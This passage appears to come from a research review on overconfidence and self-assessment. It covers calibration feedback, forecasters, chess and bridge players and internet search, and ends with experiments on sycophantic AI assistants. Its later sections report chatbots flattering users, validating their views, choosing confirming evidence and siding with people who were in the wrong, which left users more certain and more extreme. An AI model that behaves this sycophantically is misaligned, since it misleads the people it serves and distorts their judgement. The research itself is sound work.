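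Their argument is easiest to follow with a version of their example about drivers. Suppose that a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and that their chances of causing an accident in a year are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20. Drivers know these figures but not which group they belong to. After a year, 240 drivers would on average divide like this:

| Skill | No accident | Accident | Total |
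| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 33 | 47 | 80 |
| Medium | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| High | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| All | 144 | 96 | 240 |

Of the 240 drivers, 144 (60%) had no accident, and 76 of those 144 (about 53%) are highly skilled. Each accident-free driver should therefore conclude that he is probably in the top third. A driver who had an accident should put his chance at 4 in 96, or about 4%. All of them are perfectly calibrated, and their stated chances average exactly one third. Yet if they were asked "Are you probably in the top third?", 60% of them would say yes.

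Most drivers can rate themselves above average because avoiding an accident is fairly easy, so many drivers without much skill also manage it. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, show how a harder test reverses the result. Suppose 40% of people are good at something. If all of them and half of the others pass an easy test, 70% pass, and each has a 4 in 7 chance of being good. If only half of the good people and none of the others pass a hard test, just 20% will think they are good. Sound reasoning can therefore produce the pattern Zell and colleagues found, in which most people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones.

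A single rating also doesn't show how sure a person is. Someone might think there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. He could call himself above average because his IQ is probably over 100, or below average because his expected IQ is 97. Benoît, Dubra and Moore use this case in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2013) to argue that researchers need to ask about probabilities.

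### Data that would show a mistake

Suppose that a share x of a group believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top y. If their beliefs are sound, at least a share q of these people really are in the top y. They make up q × x of the whole group, and only a share y can be there, so

q × x ≤ y

At most two thirds of a group can reasonably believe that they have at least an even chance of being in the top third. Everyone can reasonably believe this about the top half, so a survey in which 90% of people say they are probably better than the median does not by itself show that anyone is overrating themselves. In a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, 82.5% of American participants placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. This exceeds the limit of 60% for the top 30%, but that limit applies only if participants meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, and Svenson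 did not ask whether they did.

Benoît and colleagues also derive two stricter checks. The first is that at least 60% of the people who give themselves at least a 60% chance of being in the top half should end up there. The second is that everyone's stated chances of being in the top half must average 50%.

They applied these checks in two experiments. In the first, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University took an easy quiz of 20 maths and logic questions. Before the quiz, they chose between winning $10 if they ranked high enough and winning $10 in a random draw with known odds. When the draw offered a 50% chance, 74% bet on being in the top half instead, and 52% bet on being in the top 30%. When it offered a 60% chance, 64% still bet on being in the top half. All of these shares are within the limits. But only 33% of those who bet on being in the top 30% ranked that high,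 when at least half should have. If their beliefs were sound, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The quiz was so easy that it barely separated people by skill, which weakens this result. The median score was 18 out of 20. Because 33 people tied on 19, the researchers had to treat 18 of the 39 places in the top 30% as randomly assigned. People who expected the quiz to be a better test of skill could have lost their bets without overrating their ability.

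The second experiment avoids this problem. In it, 74 students estimated their chance of being in the top half on a similar quiz, and their answers averaged 67%. Even if the quiz had been pure luck, the average should have been 50%, or at most 52% because the menu offered only even numbers. Students who had got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who had got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40% of them did.

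However, a student who overstated her chance by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average, so some students may have exaggerated to look confident or because they liked betting on themselves. The same exaggeration would have cost about $3 in the first experiment, yet Benoît and colleagues found roughly similar confidence in both. This is some evidence that the low cost did not matter much.

In *True Overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked each participant how likely they were to hold each possible rank. If people reason soundly, the average of these probabilities across all participants should match the actual distribution of ranks, even if nobody takes a test. Merkle and Weber concluded that sound reasoning could not account for the answers.

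Burks and colleagues asked 1,063 trainee truck drivers to guess which fifth of their class they would be in on an IQ test and a numeracy test, and paid them $2 for each correct guess. If people choose the fifth they most likely belong to, the people who belong to a fifth should choose it more often than people in any other fifth do. On the numeracy test, only 18% of the people in the middle fifth chose it, compared with 40% of those in the lowest fifth and 27% of those in the second lowest. Even if people held the sound beliefs that best fit the data, departures as large as the observed ones would occur in only about 0.1% of samples for numeracy and 0.5% for IQ.

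The trainees' personalities suggest why many overrated themselves. Among those who scored above the median on a measure of social dominance, 55% thought they were in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of the rest, but only 20% of each group actually were in the top fifth. Burks and colleagues conclude that people overrate themselves mainly to impress others, and that they may or may not believe what they report.

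Other experiments that met the same standard, including Moore and Healy's, found no overplacement. Cheung, an economist at the University of Sydney, found that groups given more detailed feedback were not overconfident overall, although some members still were and others were underconfident. Benoît and colleagues thought it was still unclear how common real overplacement is. The evidence suggests that it occurs on easy tasks, but there is much less of this evidence than the hundreds of better-than-average results would imply.

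### Why hard and easy tasks have opposite effects

People more often overestimate their own performance on hard tasks, and more often overplace themselves relative to others on easy ones. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins notes that professional golfers believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts but actually sink closer to 55%. He also cites a study in which 94% of students expected to be below average on a quiz about Amazonian plants.

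Moore and Healy explain the pattern by what people don't know. A student who feels that a quiz went well cannot tell whether she is good at it or the quiz was easy. A small model shows how she should divide the credit. Her score is the ease of the quiz plus her skill relative to others, and her impression of her score is the real score plus some error. If she expected a score of 5 for everyone, her best estimates are:

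own score = 5 + (E + S)/(E + S + N) × (impression − 5)

others' average score = 5 + E/(E + S + N) × (impression − 5)

E is the variance in how easy quizzes are, S is the variance in skill, and N is the variance of the error in her impression. Her estimate for other people moves less than her estimate for herself because she can't infer their skill from her own. If the three variances are equal, the fractions are 2/3 for herself and 1/3 for others. If her impression is accurate, these fractions give the guesses in the earlier quiz example, such as 7 for herself and 6 for the others when everyone gets 8.

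Her errors cancel out over many quizzes. But a researcher who uses only easy quizzes will see only the errors that look like overconfidence, which may be a problem for the Carnegie Mellon experiments. Benoît and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling participants how earlier groups had scored.

Missing information doesn't fully explain why people rate themselves above average. In one study described by Zell and colleagues, people rated themselves above the average person even when the researchers had given that person the same rating they had earlier chosen for themselves. In another, people who received bad feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who received none. Both results suggest that people want to see themselves favourably. But in the Carnegie Mellon study, participants who were told that the quiz measured intelligence, and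 that intelligence brings higher pay and a longer life, did not bet on themselves more often than participants who weren't told this. The wish to look good may affect loose ratings more than bets on a test.

### Traits that people define in their own favour

When people rate themselves on vague traits, they can also choose definitions that suit them. One driver may think good driving means being cautious, while another thinks it means being able to park in a tight space. If each is better than most people at what they value, both can correctly call themselves above average. Zell and colleagues cite research showing that the effect is larger for vague traits, and they suggest this is a likely reason it is larger for personality than for ability.

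This objection is separate from Benoît and Dubra's. Their drivers agree on what skill is but don't know how much of it they have, whereas people who define a trait for themselves may know exactly where they stand by their own standard. Asking for probabilities solves Benoît and Dubra's problem but not this one, so a researcher also has to name a specific task, such as answering twenty tax questions, and measure how well people do it.

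### Better-than-average ratings as the outcome of a study

These problems affect any experiment that measures whether an AI assistant raises people's self-ratings. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with flattering chatbots raised them. If participants are randomly assigned to chatbots, a difference in average ratings is good evidence that the conversations caused it, but it does not show that the higher ratings are less accurate.

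Suppose people are randomly assigned to talk to a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, then rate their intelligence from one to seven. The average is 5.5 in the flattered group and 5.0 in the other. Random assignment should make the groups about equally intelligent, so if everyone uses the scale the same way, the averages cannot both be right. Without an intelligence test, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. The flattered group may have become overconfident, or it may have been underrating itself before. The conversation might also have changed what people meant by "intelligent", or how willing they were to praise themselves, without changing what they believed about their ability.

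If a trait can be measured objectively, researchers can compare each group's self-ratings with its results. They should ask people for their expected score or their chance of reaching a given rank, because a five on a seven-point scale cannot be checked against a test result.

Studies that last for months have a further difficulty, because the comparison group can change. The accountant may correctly believe in January that she produces better tax advice than most of her colleagues. If they all start using assistants and she does not, she may be below the median by December even though her own work is as good as ever. Her January rating would then be wrong, and a lower one would be an accurate correction, not a loss of confidence. If the question is about unaided ability, her rank could instead rise because her colleagues have lost practice.

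A control group deals with this only if both groups compare themselves with the same peers. People who use an assistant every day may compare themselves with colleagues who also use one, while people without one may not. If the assistant makes the work easier for everyone, users may also rank themselves too high until they learn how much it helps others. A study can keep the comparison the same for all participants by naming the peer group and the conditions, for example accountants who took the same test in January without an assistant.

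## What feedback does to self-assessment: training experiments and natural records

If people misjudge themselves mainly because they lack information, finding out how they did should help. It often does, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of feedback. Outcome feedback is information on whether an answer was correct or how well a task went. Calibration feedback compares a person's stated confidence with her results, such as being right only 75% of the time when she said she was 90% sure. Some people also learn how they rank among others, as chess players do from their ratings, and some get praise, which may have little to do with how they performed. Psychologists were studying how feedback affects self-assessment decades before AI assistants existed.

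### Learning what "90% sure" is worth

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

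The trainees learned only how their confidence compared with their results, not the correct answer to any question. This may be why one round was enough. User C in the earlier worked example said "90%" when she was right and "80%" when she was wrong, so one look at her record would show her how to fix her ratings. The same kind of record wouldn't help user A, who said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time. He is already calibrated but still can't tell which answers to check.

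It is much harder to learn calibration from outcomes alone. No single result can show that "70% sure" was wrong, so a person would have to keep a tally of her estimates and their outcomes. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared calibration feedback with simple outcome feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Calibration feedback improved calibration, again in a single step, while outcome feedback had very little effect. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) cites several other experiments in which outcome feedback helped, but also one in which overconfident people overcorrected and became underconfident, and one in which it encouraged hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the answer all along.

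In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their trainees between three months and a year after the training. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

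| Group | Share correct | Calibration gap | Answers given with 100% confidence | Share of those correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 | 10% | 96% |
| Researchers | 75% | −6.8 | 8% | 97% |

The researchers were underconfident, apparently because they had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence. The training seems to have lasted, but the trainees were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions were hard. People's accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher on the easier half of the questions than on the harder half, so their confidence should have been higher by about the same amount. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the difference in each person's confidence by the difference in their accuracy, which gives 1 for someone who adjusts perfectly. The average was 0.30 for the trainees, 0.37 for the untrained group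 and 0.60 for the researchers.

Because nobody adjusted enough for difficulty, the size of each group's gap depended on how hard the test was. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained group would have had no gap on an easier test, where they got about 78% right. The trained group would have had no gap at about 63%, which was close to the difficulty of both this test and their training, so they may have been lucky with the questions. A researcher who tests people before and after a year of using an assistant could therefore create or hide a change in calibration just by making the second test harder or easier.

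### Lower confidence or better judgment?

Kelly and Mandel found a case in which training lowered confidence without improving judgment. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours, which taught calibration techniques and gave both outcome and calibration feedback. When asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing a city's population, the analysts began overconfident and improved. On true-or-false questions, they began underconfident and became more so. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, so the course seems to have made analysts less confident in general. The study had no control group, and practice may explain some of the change. Even so, whether the course appeared to help or harm calibration depended on the type of question.

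Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran a larger and better controlled test of outcome feedback. In their first experiment, 443 people repeatedly saw a grid of Xs and Os for half a second, said which letter was more common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw "correct" or "wrong" after each of the 330 trials, and the rest saw no feedback. Feedback did not improve metacognitive sensitivity. Average meta-d′ was 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback also did not make people better at judging which letter was more common. Haddara and Rahnev found the same in a second experiment, analysing data from 60 people who did 500 trials a day for a week.

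Feedback did bring confidence more into line with skill when people were compared with one another. In the feedback group, people who performed better tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.27. In the other group, average confidence was almost unrelated to performance, with a correlation of 0.006. Haddara and Rahnev describe this as a reduction in bias, but the correlation would be no lower if everyone in the feedback group were overconfident by the same amount. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone was over- or underconfident, because the points on the confidence scale did not stand for probabilities. The benefit disappeared when the same people then judged red and blue circles without feedback, although the task was otherwise almost identical.

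Hearing "correct" or "wrong" seems to help people set their overall confidence more sensibly without making them better at spotting their mistakes. That may be partly because there is so little to learn about a grid of letters. An accountant who finds out that she got a question on depreciation wrong also learns something about depreciation, and could be warier of such questions afterwards. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, likewise found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence, and concluded that telling right answers from wrong ones needs separate training.

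Feedback on the confidence ratings themselves may do more. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, people who received it became more metacognitively efficient. When the researchers simulated people merely shifting their confidence up or down, calibration improved but efficiency fell, so the gain was probably real. It is less clear how long such gains last. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, a group with feedback judged its own memory more accurately than a group without it in four of six practice sessions. On a later test without feedback, the two groups did equally well.

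Lopsided feedback can also make self-assessment worse. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, researchers gave people mostly positive feedback in some blocks of trials and mostly negative feedback in others. The feedback raised and lowered people's estimates of how well they had done by a very large amount, while their accuracy stayed the same. This is the closest of these experiments to a test of praise, and the effect occurred without flattering language. Someone who hears about her successes much more often than her failures could come to overrate herself even if everything she hears is true.

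### Forecasters who keep score

Weather forecasters get unusually good feedback. The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities since 1965, and forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for temperature ranges that had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. In 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. Most people do far worse, with even their 90% ranges usually missing the true value.

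Official temperature forecasts did not include probabilities, so the two forecasters' daily work had not trained them to estimate them. Some of what they had learned from forecasting rain may have carried over to temperature, but two people are too few to be sure. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from wider US programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both.

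These records show that people can be very good at judging their uncertainty, but they don't measure unaided ability, because forecasters also see guidance forecasts. One of Murphy and Winkler's 1973 experiments examined how this guidance affects forecasters' rain probabilities. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated with the guidance and have little idea how well she would do without it.

Forecasting tournaments apply similar conditions to political questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied thousands of participants over three years and found that they were overconfident by only about three percentage points. With training and teamwork, this fell to one point. Kelly and Mandel note that the training included feedback on performance and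 that it worked by reducing overconfidence. However, the participants had volunteered to be scored for years and may have been better calibrated than most people from the start.

### Students who predict their exam scores

Many students fail to learn from repeated feedback about their own ability. In *Test Prediction and Performance in a Classroom Context*, Hacker, Bol and colleagues (2000) asked undergraduates to predict their exam scores during a course. The best students predicted accurately and got better at it from exam to exam, while the weakest were grossly overconfident. Students' predictions tended to follow their earlier predictions rather than their earlier scores. Foster, Was and colleagues (2017) also found persistent overconfidence in *Even after thirteen class exams, students are still overconfident*.

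Weak students can get better at predicting their exam scores if the feedback is specific enough. In *Training Metacognition in the Classroom*, Miller and Geraci (2011) offered students extra credit for accurate predictions. This did not make their predictions more accurate when they received only minimal feedback. In a second semester-long study with more concrete feedback, low-performing students' predictions became more accurate, although their exam scores did not rise.

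Results like this need a comparison group because of regression to the mean. A student who did badly on the first exam through bad luck will probably score closer to his prediction on the next one, so he can seem more accurate without having learned anything. A teacher who picks out weak students by their grades in other courses will avoid most of this error.

More experience can also make people overconfident before it makes them accurate. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a "beginner's bubble" proposed by Sanchez and Dunning. Complete novices are not overconfident, but after a little learning their confidence rises sharply, and their skill takes time to catch up. If this is right, people who take up a new subject could become overconfident in their first months with or without an assistant, and researchers who follow only assistant users might wrongly attribute the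 overconfidence to the assistant.

### Chess and bridge players who still expect to do better

Tournament chess players tend to overestimate their ability, even though their ratings are public, precise and reflect every rated result. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. On average, they had played in tournaments for 18.8 years and put their true ability 89 points above their official rating. About 60% said their rating was too low, four times as many as said it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. Low-rated players overrated themselves most, while top players were calibrated.

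Most chess ratings use a version of the Elo system, in which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts their results. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 89 points gives an expected score of about 0.63. The typical player therefore believed he would score about 1.7 points for every point scored by an opponent with the same rating.

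One year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. This is some evidence against the explanation that their ratings lagged behind their real strength or that they were improving. But the test is stricter than it sounds, because ratings can take many games to catch up. Under a common version of the system, a rating changes after each game by 20 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A player who was really 89 points underrated, and who kept facing opponents at his official rating, would gain about 2.5 points per game at first and still be about 21 points short on average after 50 games. Some players who fell short may have been right about their strength but played too few games to reach the rating they claimed.

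The reply works for individuals but not for the group, because ratings measure only relative strength. If every player were 89 points stronger than their rating, their opponents would be too, and players with equal ratings would still split the points evenly. The players who answered the survey could be right on average only if they were much more underrated than the people they play against. That might be true of fast-improving children, but it is hard to believe of people with nearly two decades of tournament experience, so at least some of the overconfidence must be real.

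In *Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013), members of a local bridge club predicted their results before each session for two months and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other members and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept predicting better results than they got. Weaker players overestimated their results the most. Simons suggests that the players always expected to "do better this time". In *Overconfidence in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010), chess and poker players also expected to finish higher than they did, although the chess players' forecasts were at least informed by their skill.

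Experienced bridge players can judge probability very well at other moments. Kelly and Mandel list them with weather forecasters and racetrack bettors as rare examples of very good calibration. The players in that research were estimating whether a particular contract (a promise to win a certain number of tricks) would succeed, a narrow question that comes up dozens of times in an evening. Predicting how well they will do that night leaves far more room for hope. A person may therefore overpredict her next result and still know accurately how good she is, so researchers should ask about both.

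### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

Before chatbots, search engines were the closest thing to an assistant that answers questions. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked some people to look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and others to answer without looking anything up. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated areas, such as the weather or history, without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even in a version of the experiment where both groups saw the same explanations and only one group searched.

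*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their own ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people, using general-knowledge questions. Those who used Google predicted, mistakenly according to Ward, that they would know more on a later test without the internet.

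This is strong evidence that looking things up can briefly raise people's opinion of their own knowledge. Fisher and colleagues relied on self-ratings, so their results do not show that the higher ratings were less accurate. Ward's question about a later test is a better measure because the answer can be checked. These studies do not show what happens over months of searching. People might learn to discount the feeling of knowing more, or they might come to see themselves as more knowledgeable.

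Ward's explanation is that an online answer often arrives before people have finished searching their own memory, so they never find out that they didn't know. If so, a search engine adds knowledge that users mistake for their own and also removes a small piece of feedback, the experience of trying to remember something and failing. An assistant that writes a whole answer could remove more of that feedback, since the user doesn't have to pick out the relevant part of a web page.

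### What useful feedback requires, and what assistant users get

The successful cases have several things in common. Forecasters put a number on their prediction beforehand and quickly learn the outcome, which is hard to dispute. Trainees in the calibration experiments also saw how their answers compared with their stated confidence. These conditions are only a reasonable guess at what matters, because the studies differ in many other ways and no single experiment varied all of the conditions.

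Theory gives a reason for feedback to come promptly. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people with consistent beliefs should always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all their earlier judgments. Without this feedback, one mistake can affect many answers. Suppose the accountant answers twenty questions that all depend on the same rule, and she is 70% sure how the rule works. She will get either all twenty right or all twenty wrong, and will look badly calibrated in both cases. If she learns the result of the first question before answering the second, she can correct the rest.

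An assistant replies within seconds, but its reply doesn't establish whether the work is right. An accountant may wait a year to hear from the tax authority whether the advice was right, and usually she will hear nothing, which could mean that the advice was correct or that nobody checked. Computer code is an exception because it often fails at once if it is wrong. An essay or a business plan may never have a clear result, and the assistant's opinion of it may be too kind.

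Chess players see the results of their own moves, but even perfect outcome feedback would usually measure how well the accountant does with the assistant's help. Suppose 90% of the answers she sends to clients are right, and every client promptly tells her whether the answer was right. She would get the same feedback whether her success rate without the assistant was 60% or 85%. If she assumes that her record reflects her own ability, each success will make her more confident about a skill she isn't testing.

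Ordinary users also rarely write down what they expect. Without a written prediction, the accountant can easily decide afterwards that the assistant's answer was what she would have said anyway. Writing down her own answer and her confidence before she asks would solve both problems, because she could then compare her first answer with the correct one. But this may not be enough, since the bridge players made predictions, quickly got clear results, and still stayed overoptimistic. Bridge is played in pairs, however, so their results also reflected their partners' play.

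### An assistant that keeps score

An assistant could supply the missing feedback. Before helping, it could ask for the user's own answer and a confidence rating, then check the answer and add both to a running record. After a few weeks, it could show the user that, for example, answers given with 85% confidence were right only 65% of the time. The early calibration experiments suggest that one good summary could produce most of the improvement, although the summary in those experiments came after 200 judgments. Short records are noisy. A perfectly calibrated person who gives twenty answers with 80% confidence will, by chance, get fewer than 70% or more than 90% of them right about one time in six.

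Such feedback could also correct people who underrate themselves. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, people did a memory task in which they sometimes had to rely on memory and sometimes on reminders. Those without feedback underestimated how well they would do in both cases, while those with feedback showed no significant bias. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, underconfidence fell from 14.5 points before a similar task to 6.3 afterwards. It fell even among people who got no feedback, so practice without help may be informative in itself. A user who underrates her own knowledge might ask an assistant things she could have answered alone, and regularly trying on her own would show her this.

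The assistant would need to mark answers accurately. Suppose it marks 10% of answers wrongly, at random. A user who is right 60% of the time would appear right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), which is close enough. But a user who is right 95% of the time would appear right only 86% of the time, so she would look overconfident and might lower her confidence for no reason. If the assistant excuses wrong answers to please users, their records will look too good. The most useful questions are therefore those whose answers the assistant can check against a reliable source, and they should include easy ones, so that users don't simply learn to be less sure of everything.

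## Agreement and praise from assistants: a formal model and experiments

In practice, assistants tend to give feedback that is too generous. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by asking for feedback on the same arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without a remark from the user. If the remark had no effect, the feedback with it would be more positive in about half of the comparisons that showed a difference. It was more positive in 79.5% of them when the user claimed to have written the work, and in 94.7% when the user claimed to like it. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement lowered these figures to about 65%.

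Praise for a user's own work could distort self-assessment directly. But most of the research so far is about agreement with users' opinions.

### How agreement can make a rational person overconfident

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an unbiased user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She states a hypothesis, and the assistant replies with examples chosen to fit it. She treats each example as independent evidence about the world, so she becomes more confident, even though the assistant would have chosen examples that fit her hypothesis whether or not it was true.

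Suppose 100 accountants are unsure whether a new tax rule means A or B, and each thinks A is 60% likely. Under A, 80% of past rulings would favour the taxpayer, and under B only 20% would. The accountants suggest each meaning to an assistant in proportion to how likely they think it is, so 60 suggest A and 40 suggest B. The assistant then shows each accountant one ruling, picked as if her suggestion were correct.

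| Meaning suggested | Accountants | Shown a ruling for the taxpayer | Shown a ruling against | Average belief in own suggestion, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 48 | 12 | 60% | 74% |
| B | 40 | 8 | 32 | 40% | 61% |

Both groups are now more confident in what they suggested. Yet the average belief in A across all 100 accountants is still exactly 60%, because the two groups moved in opposite directions and their changes cancel out. The average would be the same whichever meaning was correct, since the truth did not influence which rulings they saw.

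The general argument takes only a few lines. Let p(h) be a user's belief in hypothesis h before she sees an example d. Her belief afterwards is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is how often a user expects to see d, given everything she believes. Because users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the assistant draws examples from whatever they state, d also appears with frequency P(d). The average belief afterwards is the sum of p(h | d)P(d) over all possible examples, which equals p(h) because P(d) cancels. On average, users see the mixture of evidence they expected, so their average belief doesn't change.

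With more rulings, almost all of the first group would become nearly certain of A, and almost all of the second would become nearly certain of B. If B is correct, 40% of the accountants are right throughout, but their average confidence in their own suggestion rises from 52% to nearly 100%, so their calibration gap grows from +12 to about +60. An assistant that ignored their suggestions and picked rulings at random would have lowered the average belief in A from 60% to 39% after one ruling, and eventually to almost zero.

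The exact cancellation depends on users stating hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 accountants suggested A because it seemed more likely, their average belief in A would rise to 74% even if A were wrong, and in that case their beliefs would be less accurate than before.

A more important assumption is that the user doesn't know how the assistant picks its examples. If she knew that it would show her fitting rulings regardless of the truth, she would see that such a ruling is equally likely under A and under B. She would then stay at 60%, having learned nothing but not been misled. If she knew that the assistant picked half of its rulings to fit and half at random, a ruling that supported A should move her from 60% to about 71%, instead of the 86% a trusting user would reach.

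But users rarely know the proportion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated rational users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them. According to The Decoder, this knowledge made a spiral into false certainty much less likely but did not rule it out, because flattery isn't always easy to recognise. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also made a spiral less likely but still possible, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention.

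### A guessing game with five assistants

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people suspect something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from an assistant based on GPT-5.1. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

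Every sequence in the three scripted conditions obeyed the true rule, but the assistant chose sequences differently in each condition. If a participant guessed "increases by two", the confirming assistant might offer 8-10-12 and the disconfirming one 2-8-14. The third scripted assistant picked from a list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed. The default assistant had no instructions about choosing sequences.

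| Assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With a fifth assistant, which had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically but none about sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

The results for confidence are clearer than those for discovery. Confidence rose significantly with the default assistant, about as much as with the confirming one. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the confirming assistant would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but the difference was not significant (8.4% against 14.1%). The default assistant led to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The large difference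 between the default and random assistants is statistically secure, but it was not among their main predictions.

Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who felt lost may have been more likely to quit, but this can't explain the main results. Even if everyone missing from the random group had kept their original confidence, the average would still have fallen by about 48 points. And if a sixth of that group had quit and none of the quitters would have found the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

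The figures also imply that users of the default assistant were badly calibrated. Average confidence fell by 57 points among people who saw random sequences, so it must have started at 57 or higher. All participants made their first guess about the same sequence, so the default group probably started at a similar level and ended above 60. Only 5.9% of them were right, which suggests a calibration gap of more than +50. Part of this gap comes from the puzzle, which tends to lead people to a wrong first guess. But the default group kept its confidence in that guess, while people who saw random sequences lost most of theirs.

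The game favours the model in one respect, because participants could learn about the rule only from the sequences the assistant picked. An accountant, by contrast, can open the tax code or ask a colleague.

### Politics and quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total, in which Steve Rathje and colleagues studied opinions that people already held. Hedrih (2026) describes the methods in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people,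 used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also caused the rise mentioned earlier in people's better-than-average ratings of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result is the most relevant to self-assessment, but it is odd, because a chat about gun control provides little information about a person's intelligence and hardly any about whether they are more empathetic than others.

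The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the model, in which the effect comes entirely from the selection of evidence. It also fits the guessing game, where users of the enthusiastic assistant found the rule at least as often as users of the default assistant.

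*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people judge their own behaviour. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that each writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

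Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got endorsing replies rated themselves more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the first two experiments and 1.04 in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends.

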